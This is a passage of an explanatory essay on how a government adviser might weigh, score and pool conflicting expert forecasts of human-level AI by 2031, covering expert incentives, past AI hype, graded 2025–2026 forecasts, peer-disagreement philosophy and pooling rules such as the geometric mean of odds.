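| AI researchers | How current systems work and where they fail | What most jobs involve |
| Company leaders | Unreleased systems and spending plans | An outside check on their own plans |
| Superforecasters | Turning mixed evidence into probabilities | Technical detail |
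| Economists | How technologies spread and change work | What future systems will be able to do |
| Specialist forecasters | The evidence on AI trends, and the arguments about it | Knowledge of particular industries |

Paul's claim is about the tasks that fill most of a country's paid hours, so judging it requires knowledge from at least the first and fourth rows.

Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answer to a field's main question from knowing the evidence and how prominent people in the field interpret it. Specialist forecasters clearly have the second kind of expertise about when human-level AI will arrive, but nobody has yet shown the first kind, because no date has been confirmed.

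Karnofsky considered the objection that the discussion of these questions was small, homogeneous and insular, and that he should come back when hundreds of experts had examined the claims and reached a consensus. He agreed with the description but did not think people should wait for a consensus. He wrote that a field might take too long to form, and that people are more likely to find the flaw in an argument if it becomes well known. He also thought that anyone who ignores every claim without an expert consensus is sure to miss important things early on. He disclosed that he helped to run Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the reports he relied on.

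His first and third reasons are about when to act, so they affect the burden of proof for action but not the probability. His second reason does affect the probability, but only slightly, because the lack of a rebuttal is weak evidence when few capable people have looked for one, and by his own account few had.

### What each group stands to gain

Company leaders have the most obvious conflict of interest. In the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader complained that the piece opened with the opinions of chief executives, who compete for investment and so are highly motivated to give the shortest timelines they can. The reader added that we don't take tobacco executives' word on the safety of tobacco.

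Experts' motives can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise without distortion if companies mainly fund research on their most promising drugs, but it would still be a mistake for readers to ignore who funded the research.

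The reason a motive lowers the value of someone's word is that it makes them likely to say the same thing even if it is false. Suppose an expert with nothing to gain would say "human-level AI is coming by 2031" 90% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't. Hearing this would give the adviser a Bayes factor of 3 and take her from 20% to 43%. A company leader might say it 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it isn't. His Bayes factor is only about 1.2, which would take her to 23%. (The rates are assumed and the results calculated.)

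But this applies only to what he asks her to take on trust. If he also publishes figures showing how much of his company's code AI now writes, and an independent group checks them, they are as good as anybody else's. She should ask what he chose not to publish, but his motive is no reason to think the argument is wrong. Giving a claim less weight also doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. A Bayes factor of 1.2 still slightly favors the claim, and a leader's enthusiasm would count against early arrival only if he were more likely to express it when the claim was false.

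Knowing when experts formed an opinion can help show whether their interests influenced it. Amodei and Olah were among the young researchers who advised Karnofsky in 2016, before they co-founded Anthropic, so a wish to sell its products can't explain their views at the time. But they had already chosen careers in AI, and people who expect little from a technology seldom choose to work on it.

Someone who finds early human-level AI both plausible and frightening is much more likely to spend years forecasting it than someone who finds the idea silly. This kind of selection is harder to see than a financial interest, and it affects specialist forecasters most. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 published forecasts in one collection came from one blogger's series of interviews, the field's founders, or a tight-knit group of futurists who had gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s. The contractors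 who compiled the collection worked with an organisation that one of those futurists had co-founded. Muehlhauser thought that people with different social connections, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

Specialists may also want something their forecasts would support. Lifland and colleagues argue in the same article that if AI researchers are about to be automated, the industry urgently needs to pause. They presumably want this because they expect danger soon, but anyone who campaigns for a pause also has a reason to find early dates convincing.

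In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews describes the risk of too heavily discounting the views of people who have staked their careers on AI becoming hugely important. He knew several, including Olah, and thought at the time that they were making a pretty bad bet. The bet succeeded far beyond what he had imagined. Staking a career on a technology is good evidence that someone is sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who did so for technologies that failed are now much less prominent, and few journalists write about them.

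Academics have interests as well. A researcher who has spent twenty years on an alternative to language models has a reason to doubt that language models will be enough to reach human-level AI, and the reaction to Dreyfus suggests how a community may treat a critic of its methods. But the need for grants can create the opposite incentive. Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders find very hard to detect because the experts they would ask share the bias. Either group's interests could explain why the academics in Field and colleagues' interviews were more sceptical than the company researchers.

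Superforecasters have little money at stake in AI, but they earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within a few years, where a forecast of little change is often right. Economists have spent their careers studying an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. Even the adviser has an interest, since her government would find it convenient if no expensive preparations were needed.

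### How common the early hype was

AI researchers' early forecasts were inaccurate. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

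Muehlhauser checked the original sources of many such predictions and found that people commonly exaggerate some of the most famous. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service.

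A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quotes Minsky making an even bolder prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied having said it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described a robot that could supposedly wander the moon for months, though according to a later history the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

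Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Investors became excited again in the early 1980s, but mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Senior researchers warned against this enthusiasm at a 1984 meeting, where they introduced the term "AI winter". The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three published predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992.

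Even near the peak of early optimism about AI, the famous optimists were not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Most early publications on AI gave no forecast at all, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write one. The surviving quotations therefore make the field look more overconfident than it was.

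The past failures are still a reason for caution today. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI scientists believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have understood the core of human intelligence. They wrongly inferred that success at one difficult task would lead to success at all the others. A forecaster who now argues that AI will master every occupation because it can produce mathematical proofs is making the same kind of inference and needs a better defence of it. The failures are a much weaker reason to doubt a forecaster who relies on something else, such as measured progress across many kinds of work.

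### Scoring recent forecasts

Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because facts that only experts know today often become obvious later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, the adviser couldn't have judged in 2025 whether a forecast of the next year's AI test scores was sensible, but now she can look up the result.

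The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the short-term questions in its 2022 tournament and finds no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and subject experts. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

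Forecasters also predicted the results of several AI tests well in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% and an actual best score of 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 12.6 points too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use.

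In October 2026, Todd scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress, and concluded that almost everyone had been too slow. By his account superforecasters underestimated progress the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the figures behind his ranking:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
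|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
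| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Epoch AI's figure for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches the 40% he gives for that date. Epoch AI's article covers only 2025, and much of the surprise on FrontierMath came in 2026, so the two articles disagree less than they seem to about how well people forecast.

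Todd also took part in the debate he is judging. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that AI wasn't overhyped suits him. But he reports his own misses in detail, and anyone can check many of the figures.

*AI 2027* is another useful check because Kokotajlo and colleagues made specific predictions in it and readers widely considered it extreme. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In July they raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. At 75%, a development that takes a year in the scenario would take 16 months (calculated). Todd, citing a later update, gives a range of 70–90%. The estimate also depends on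 the method, since the February figure would have been between 75% and 84% if Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged over individual predictions instead of groups of them.

The scenario was too fast on average, but too slow on some of the measures that matter most for what happens next. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario, which agrees with Todd. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that the amount by which AI was speeding up AI research was ahead too, by five months.

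Company leaders look worse on another measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September, five had been settled and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions by Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their loudness can't show how accurate company leaders are on average. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, while Todd considers how late it was.

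Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. He calls their predictions only a little too optimistic, but by his rule events can take up to three times as long as predicted. Applied to Hassabis's October forecast of AGI in two to three years, the rule gives a range of two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035 (calculated). The adviser's deadline falls in the middle of that range. However, the rule comes from short-term predictions about specific abilities, so she has little reason to trust it over nine years.

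Many of the boldest forecasts can't be scored yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. The grader judged three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track, four to be open or too early to assess, and one to be clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available AI models would become less important.

### The surprise in mathematics

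In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, on the equations that describe fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Both solutions came less than two years after the survey, compared with the roughly thirty years that the median researcher had expected (calculated).

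LEAP's experts came closer in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040, but only about 10% by 2027. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

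A single surprise helps the adviser compare forecasters, but it doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because things with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. If somebody else had said 40%, the event would be nearly six times as likely on that forecast as on Todd's (calculated), and the adviser should shift her trust accordingly. She should make that shift only once, because FrontierMath scores, the Millennium Prize Problems and the hundreds of other open problems that AI solved in 2026 all reflect the same rapid advance in mathematical reasoning. A forecaster who missed one was likely to miss them all.

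Todd's explanation of his errors supports this. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether it would continue at the faster rate or fall back, so he often chose a forecast halfway between. The faster rate continued, so his early forecasts were too low on one measure after another. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

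### Whether the errors carry over

The experts underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming, but this does not by itself show that their forecasts for human-level AI are also too slow. Most of the same forecasters had expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. He had himself written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

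One explanation is that the tests measure only a small part of what people do at work. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which revisited AI Impacts' 2016 survey, noted that by 2023 AI could write a high-school essay but still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds. If abilities continue to arrive this unevenly, forecasters who are far off about mathematics may be only slightly off, or not at all, about most paid work. Tests of AI on real work give more direct evidence for judging forecasts about paid work.

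The other explanation is delay, since AI may already be able to do a good deal of work that employers haven't yet given it. The small economic effects would then reflect adoption more than ability, and Paul's claim is about ability. The two explanations have opposite implications for his claim, and GDP figures can't separate them. The adviser should treat the small effects as slight evidence against his forecast. Assuming they were 85% likely at this stage if human-level AI will arrive by 2031, and 97% likely if it won't, they would lower a probability of 20% only to about 18%.

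A more direct test is to compare how well people with short and long timelines for human-level AI predicted 2025's benchmark scores. If accuracy about benchmarks carries over to long-range forecasts, and short timelines are right, the people who hold them should have done better. Epoch AI found that the two groups did about equally well. This doesn't show that long timelines are correct, because a year is a short test and the largest surprises in mathematics came afterwards. But it gives the adviser little reason to prefer Paul to Ruth based on benchmark forecasts.

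A forecaster's record also depends on the period it covers. Someone who always expected little to change would have done well in the 2022 tournament, and someone who always expected rapid progress would have done well in the past 18 months, but neither habit is a skill. A forecaster who in 2025 had predicted both the leap in mathematics and the quiet labour market would be more impressive. Groups can also change their habits. Superforecasters were among the slowest in Todd's scoring, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress on METR's measure of software tasks than the experts did.

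If the errors did carry over, the adviser's choice of correction would matter more than the choice between Ruth and Paul. LEAP's answers from spring 2026 implied roughly an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. That rises to about 17% if AGI arrives in half the time the experts expected, and to about 36% if it arrives in a quarter of the time (both calculated by spreading the probability evenly between LEAP's dates). FrontierMath scores rose at least four times as fast as Todd had forecast, and a correction based on them would give 36% or more. The effects on GDP were close to what was expected, so a correction based on them would leave the chance at about 8%.

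The larger correction is hard to justify because it would count the same error twice. The panel answered in April and May, after a year in which its members could see AI beating their earlier forecasts, so some of them had presumably adjusted already, as Todd had. It is also hard to justify leaving the 8% unchanged, because the experts gave it before AI had solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems and before METR published its estimate for Anthropic.

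## Combining forecasts that disagree

The adviser still has forecasts that differ after allowing for what each group knows, wants and has got wrong before. D'Qrill, in *Higher-order evidence, reliability, and peer disagreement*, describes a minister with almost the same problem. The minister commissions a report on whether some claim is true, and a dozen experts send her probabilities that don't all match. She knows nothing else about the claim and must choose her own probability. Unlike the adviser, who has only a rough idea, she knows how reliable each expert is.

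Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two equally good judges look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions. If Ruth says 5% and Paul says 30%, should either of them change their estimate after hearing the other's?

### How far to move towards someone who disagrees

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that each person should think the other just as likely to be right. This *equal-weight view* draws on earlier work by David Christensen. For Ruth and Paul, it suggests a shared estimate of about 17.5% (calculated), although Elga warns that his view is not a general instruction to average.

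Elga's main argument uses horse races as an example. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close finishes without ever learning which horse won, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you may be 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about seventy times and are the better judge. Elga thinks it absurd to count this as evidence of your superiority, because you have learned only that the two of you often disagree.

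Christensen supplied a case that seems to count against equal weight. Two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Elga agrees that the first friend can surely trust her own answer, because before doing the sum she would have expected that if her friend's answer struck her as crazy, the mistake would be her friend's. This reasoning doesn't help her if her friend finds $28 just as crazy and each of them has been wrong in about half of such disputes. AI forecasters are often in that position. Schmidt's prediction about mathematics sounded absurd to Marcus little more than a year before it came true, so an expert's sense that a forecast is absurd is weak evidence against it.

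Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal-weight view undermines itself. Some capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it when they meet one of them. This is a serious problem if the view is meant as a universal law of reasoning, but the adviser can still use equal weights as a rule of thumb.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view considers only people's opinions of the evidence and ignores the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it, and one says 70% and the other 90%. On the equal-weight view, once they split the difference, it is reasonable for both to believe 80%.

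Kelly holds that people should weigh the original evidence and one another's opinions together, which he calls the *total evidence view*. If Ruth read the evidence correctly and Paul didn't, she should move towards him less than he should move towards her. She should still move a little, because she can't be certain that she, not Paul, read it correctly. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom independently declare it unsound. She should become less sure of the proof, even though it is valid.

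Kelly's view is hard for Ruth and Paul to apply, because each will think it favours them. Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning to the person doing it. He replies that the two still aren't equally justified, which may well be true, but it gives neither Ruth nor Paul a way to find out who should move further. His view is more useful to an outsider such as the adviser. Where she can check a piece of evidence for herself, such as a revenue figure or a test result, she shouldn't let a count of opinions replace it.

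Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, goes further than Elga. In his 2017 Effective Altruism Forum post, *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he says he thinks that on nearly every subject people should believe what they would expect a consensus of the relevant experts to believe, and give their own reasoning no extra weight for being theirs. He separates what someone's own reasoning suggests from what they believe all things considered. Paul could then say, "My own reasoning gives 30%, but once I count everyone who disagrees with me I believe 15%."

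The adviser should ask for both numbers. If Paul tells her only the 15% and she averages it with the forecasts of the people he has already deferred to, she counts those forecasts twice.

Modesty works well for a patient who reads that nearly all cardiologists agree, but less well where people dispute who the experts are, because the reader must then use her own judgement to decide whom to defer to. A reader who defers to AI company researchers and one who defers to labour economists can both follow Lewis's advice and reach forecasts decades apart. If everybody follows his advice in public, forecasters who report the consensus add no information to it, and a mistake in it can survive for a long time.

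### Who counts as a peer

The equal-weight view seems to require people to give up their opinions on everything that clever friends dispute, which Elga calls the problem of spinelessness. He answers that real disputes contain fewer peers than people assume. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether rights are central to ethics, and much else that bears on the question. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she thinks Beth is wrong about so many related matters that she wouldn't expect Beth to be right about this one.

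Opinions about AI also come in clusters. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) describes three views that many people in AI and AI safety share: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone who accepts all three will probably consider others who accept them good judges of AI, while someone who rejects all three will probably consider those people poor judges. On Elga's account, both may be following the equal-weight view correctly, though he admits that in practice it means deferring most to people who already think as you do.

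That is a poor result for a government, because if Paul chose the adviser's panel using only people he counts as peers, she would hear from people like him. Elga thinks that when a disagreement goes deep enough, there is no fact about how much one side would trust the other if it set aside everything in dispute. Asking Ruth and Paul to rate each other more fairly might therefore not help either.

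Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes the philosopher Matheson's distinction between idealised disagreements, in which two known peers have shared all their evidence, and everyday ones. In everyday disagreements, people share only some of their information, many parties take part over a long time, and it is hard to tell who is in the better position to judge. Disagreements over AI forecasts have all these features, and company staff also know things they may not disclose.

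The adviser has an advantage over Ruth and Paul because she has few commitments on the surrounding issues. She can ask who she would have expected to be right before hearing anyone's answer, using only evidence an outsider can check. Past accuracy gave her little reason to prefer either of them, so she can reasonably start with equal weights and change them for a stated reason. But she should not give equal weight to everyone with an opinion. Someone who has never considered how AI might do physical work is not a peer on Paul's claim, however respected they are in machine learning.

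Kelly and Elga agree that if many reliable people each work through a question independently, their combined opinion should outweigh almost any one person's reading of the evidence. Elga says that someone with 99 such peers should let their views overwhelm her own. But fairly few people have worked through AI forecasting questions in detail, and they read each other constantly, so the underlying evidence matters more relative to their combined opinion than it would in a large, settled science.

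### Three pooling rules

Suppose three forecasters give the adviser their probabilities of human-level AI by the end of 2031. Maya says 50%, Tom 20% and Irene 2%. All three mean the same thing by "human-level AI", and the adviser has no reason to trust one more than another. *Pooling* means combining their probabilities into one by a stated rule, and three rules are common.

The *median* is the middle forecast when she puts them in order, which is Tom's 20%.

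The *arithmetic mean of probabilities* is the ordinary average:

*p* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*.

Here it is (50% + 20% + 2%) / 3, or 24%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more steps. She turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

*o*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

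*o* = (*o*<sub>1</sub> × *o*<sub>2</sub> × … × *o*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*p* = *o* / (1 + *o*).

Maya's odds are 1, Tom's are 0.25 and Irene's are about 0.0204. Their product is about 0.0051, and its cube root is about 0.172, which corresponds to a probability of about 15%.

The rules differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. The table shows what happens when one of the three becomes nearly certain (the forecasts are assumed and the results calculated):

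| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 2% | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| 50%, 20%, 0.01% | 20% | 23% | 2.8% |
| 50%, 20%, 0% | 20% | 23% | 0% |
| 99.99%, 20%, 2% | 20% | 41% | 79% |

If Irene lowers her forecast from 2% to 0.01% while the other two stay at 50% and 20%, the mean falls by less than one percentage point and the median doesn't change. The forecast from the geometric mean of odds falls from 15% to 2.8%. If she says exactly zero, that forecast is zero whatever the others say.

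Whether that is a fault depends on whether Irene's confidence is justified. Going from 2% to 0.01% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200 (calculated), and a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 0.01% to many such events should see about one in 10,000 of them happen. If Irene is that good, the arithmetic mean discards most of her information. Adamczewski argues for the geometric mean of odds on these grounds, using an example with two forecasters. When one says 10% and the other changes from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean moves only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds moves from 3.2% to 1%. He adds that this larger change is desirable only if the extreme forecast deserves to be taken at face value, and it may just be overconfident.

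He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on AI Impacts' survey. For nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to researchers' answers were so close to 0 or 1 that the pooled result became 0 or 1 too.

One fix is to set limits, for example by treating every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%. Irene's 0.01% then counts as 1%, and the pooled forecast is about 12% (calculated). But the result depends largely on the limits chosen. Adamczewski found that the mean of the survey answers roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with limits at about 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, because the survey itself asked people when the probability would reach 10% and 90%. In the adviser's example, raising Irene's 2% to 10% also brings the pooled forecast close to the mean, at about 23% (calculated).

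The adviser has good reason to distrust AI forecasts very close to 0% or 100%. No one has a record of predicting events like the arrival of human-level AI, and experts have recently given low probabilities to advances in mathematics that arrived within two years. She might reasonably report the median and the mean, add the geometric mean of odds with stated limits, and say how far apart the three are. If she chooses a single rule, she should choose it before she sees the result.

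### Shared and private evidence

The rules also imply different things about what the forecasters know. Suppose two people start at 10% and both say 20% after studying the subject. Every rule in the table would give 20%. If they read the same reports, 20% is right, because the second person adds little except a check on the first.

But suppose one has spent the year testing robots and the other has been inside a company watching AI do research, and neither knows what the other found. Each has evidence that raises the probability from 10% to 20%, which is a Bayes factor of 2.25. The adviser now has both pieces of evidence and should multiply the two Bayes factors, which brings her to 36% (calculated), higher than either forecast and therefore higher than any average of them.

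In general, if everyone starts from the same odds *o*<sub>0</sub> and the evidence is independent, the combined odds are

*o*<sub>0</sub> × *B*<sub>1</sub> × *B*<sub>2</sub> × … × *B*<sub>n</sub>,

where each *B* is one forecaster's Bayes factor. The geometric mean of odds works out to the same expression with the *n*th root taken of the product of the *B*s. It therefore suits a group who have all looked at one body of evidence and disagree about how strong it is.

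The starting probability greatly affects the combined forecast for Maya, Tom and Irene. If all three started at 10% and had entirely separate evidence, the combined probability would be about 29%. If they started from the adviser's historical prior of 1.3%, it would be about 97% (both calculated), because even Irene's 2% would be above the prior, so her evidence would count slightly in favour. The 97% is not credible, because the three have used the same AI models and read the same test results, so their evidence is not separate.

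The arithmetic mean suits a different situation, in which the adviser thinks one of the three understands AI correctly but doesn't know which. She then gives each a one-third chance of being right, which yields 24%. Those shares should change as news arrives. Suppose a new result triples everybody's odds of arrival by 2031. Updating the three forecasts and averaging them again with equal weights gives her 41%, but updating her own 24% directly gives 49% (both calculated). The second answer is the consistent one, because Maya expected that sort of news more than Irene did and should now get a larger share. The geometric mean of odds gives 34% either way.

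Taking the median requires the fewest assumptions about anyone's evidence. The median depends only on the order of the forecasts and the value of the middle one, so it protects the adviser against a typing error or a joke answer. For the same reason, it makes no use of any special knowledge Maya or Irene might have.

### Counting copies as separate forecasts

None of the rules protects the adviser against copied forecasts. If four of Maya's colleagues adopt her 50% without doing any work of their own, the adviser has seven forecasts. The median rises from 20% to 50%, the mean from 24% to 39%, and the geometric mean of odds from 15% to 32% (all calculated), although no one has learned anything about AI.

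Real cases are usually milder than outright copying. On 13 November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel explained why he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought it was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thanks Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. Patel also cites METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz discusses both Patel's change of mind and Lifland and colleagues' new dates as reactions to METR's report. Patel had his own reasons too, including months of argument with people who disagreed, but his forecast still adds much less to Kokotajlo's than a forecast from someone who had never spoken to any of them.

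Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated opinions are worth. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With six forecasters and a correlation of 0.6 (assumed), that is 1.5 independent forecasts. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, since even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than 1.7 (both calculated). One new forecaster who uses different evidence would add more than all of them.

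Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of human-level AI, because none of the errors are known yet. The adviser can instead sort the forecasts by their main source of evidence, pool within each group, and then pool the groups. In the example with Maya's four colleagues, this returns her to the original three numbers.

### Averaging dates and mixing questions

People often combine forecasts by averaging the median dates. If one forecaster has a median of 2028 and another has a median of 2072, the average is 2050, the same as for two forecasters who both say 2050. But the two pairs have very different implications for the adviser's deadline, the end of 2031. The forecaster with the 2028 median must give at least a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive by then, so the first pair's mean probability is at least 25%, whatever the other forecaster thinks. The second pair's mean could easily be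 5%.

Averaging dates also gives a misleading result when anyone answers with an enormous number of years, as a few researchers did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Adamczewski reports that the median number of years respondents gave until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70, while the mean was about 784,000. The adviser should instead ask everyone for a probability of arrival by the end of 2031 and pool those.

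She also has to make sure that the probabilities are for the same event. In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that this estimate assumes nobody slows development down. The LEAP panel's answers implied a probability of roughly 8% for AGI, as LEAP defines it, by the end of 2031. The average of 33% and 8% is about 21%, but that isn't the probability of any event, because the two forecasts differ in their dates, in what the AI can do and in whether they allow for a slowdown.

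She also cannot treat Christiano's one in three as a lower limit for the probability of her own event, because a system might be able to overthrow a government and still be unable to lay bricks. She could use a forecast for AI that does every task as a lower limit. Christiano's figure would also have to be lowered to allow for a slowdown.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil discuss the same event

Kokotajlo has long been known for predicting early dates and Erdil for predicting late ones. Erdil's earlier episode of Patel's podcast opened with a section called "AGI will take another 3 decades". On 27 November 2026, Patel released a conversation between the two. He writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that he had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he had thought.

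Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Superintelligence and full automation are different events, so the thirteen years between these dates are not a direct measure of how much the two forecasters disagree.

Patel also gives their probabilities for an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. According to Patel, both agree that this is not a huge difference. A Bayes factor of 4 would take Erdil from 20% to 50% (calculated). In odds, Erdil, the supposed sceptic, is much further from the historical starting point than from 50%. The adviser's method of counting years since 1956 gives about 0.5% for a similar event by the end of 2028, and getting from there to Erdil's 20% takes a factor of about 46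 (both calculated).

In the conversation, Erdil himself gives a slightly different figure, 10–20% over the next three years (to late 2029), for the process that would produce such AI, called a *software-only singularity*. Companies would have fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, but better AI would use both far more efficiently to improve AI research. The improved AI would do the same again, until perhaps ten years of progress took place in six months. If Erdil's true figure for Patel's event is 10%, the Bayes factor between his forecast and one of 50% is 9 (calculated).

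Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might come in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to then accelerate, probably a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly as it does. Erdil names this feedback loop as the main difference between them, and thinks the evidence for it is too weak to support high confidence.

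Splitting the forecast into steps shows how disagreement about a single step can produce the whole gap. Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave a 70% chance that AI research will be fully automated before 2029. If Kokotajlo then gave a 75% chance that this would lead to AI better than any human expert in time, his overall figure would be about 53%. If Erdil gave that step 29%, his would be about 20%. In that case, the most useful new evidence would be about how much faster research goes when AI does more of it while computing power stays fixed, and another survey of median dates would help very little.

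After the conversation, the participants also still disagreed on questions that had little to do with dates, including how well future AI would treat people and how much it matters that current AI mostly seems to be nice. Erdil thought it was too early to pause development. Two people can therefore give similar probabilities and recommend different things.

If the adviser takes Kokotajlo's figure as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, their mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 33% (both calculated). The two rules give similar results because neither forecast is extreme. She should not use either number as her answer, because two guests on a podcast are not a sample of experts, both follow the same debate closely, and their event has an earlier deadline and a higher standard than hers. The two forecasts do give her a better question for her other experts, which is how much AI research would speed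 up if AI did all of it on the computers that companies already have.

### What a wide spread shows

Although the answers range from 2% to 50%, Maya, Tom and Irene all think human-level AI by 2031 is possible but no more likely than not. A minister may still conclude from the range that nobody knows anything. But even if the three opinions contained no information, the adviser would have to go back to her prior of 1% to 3%, which is also a forecast, and ignorance would not justify replacing it with zero.

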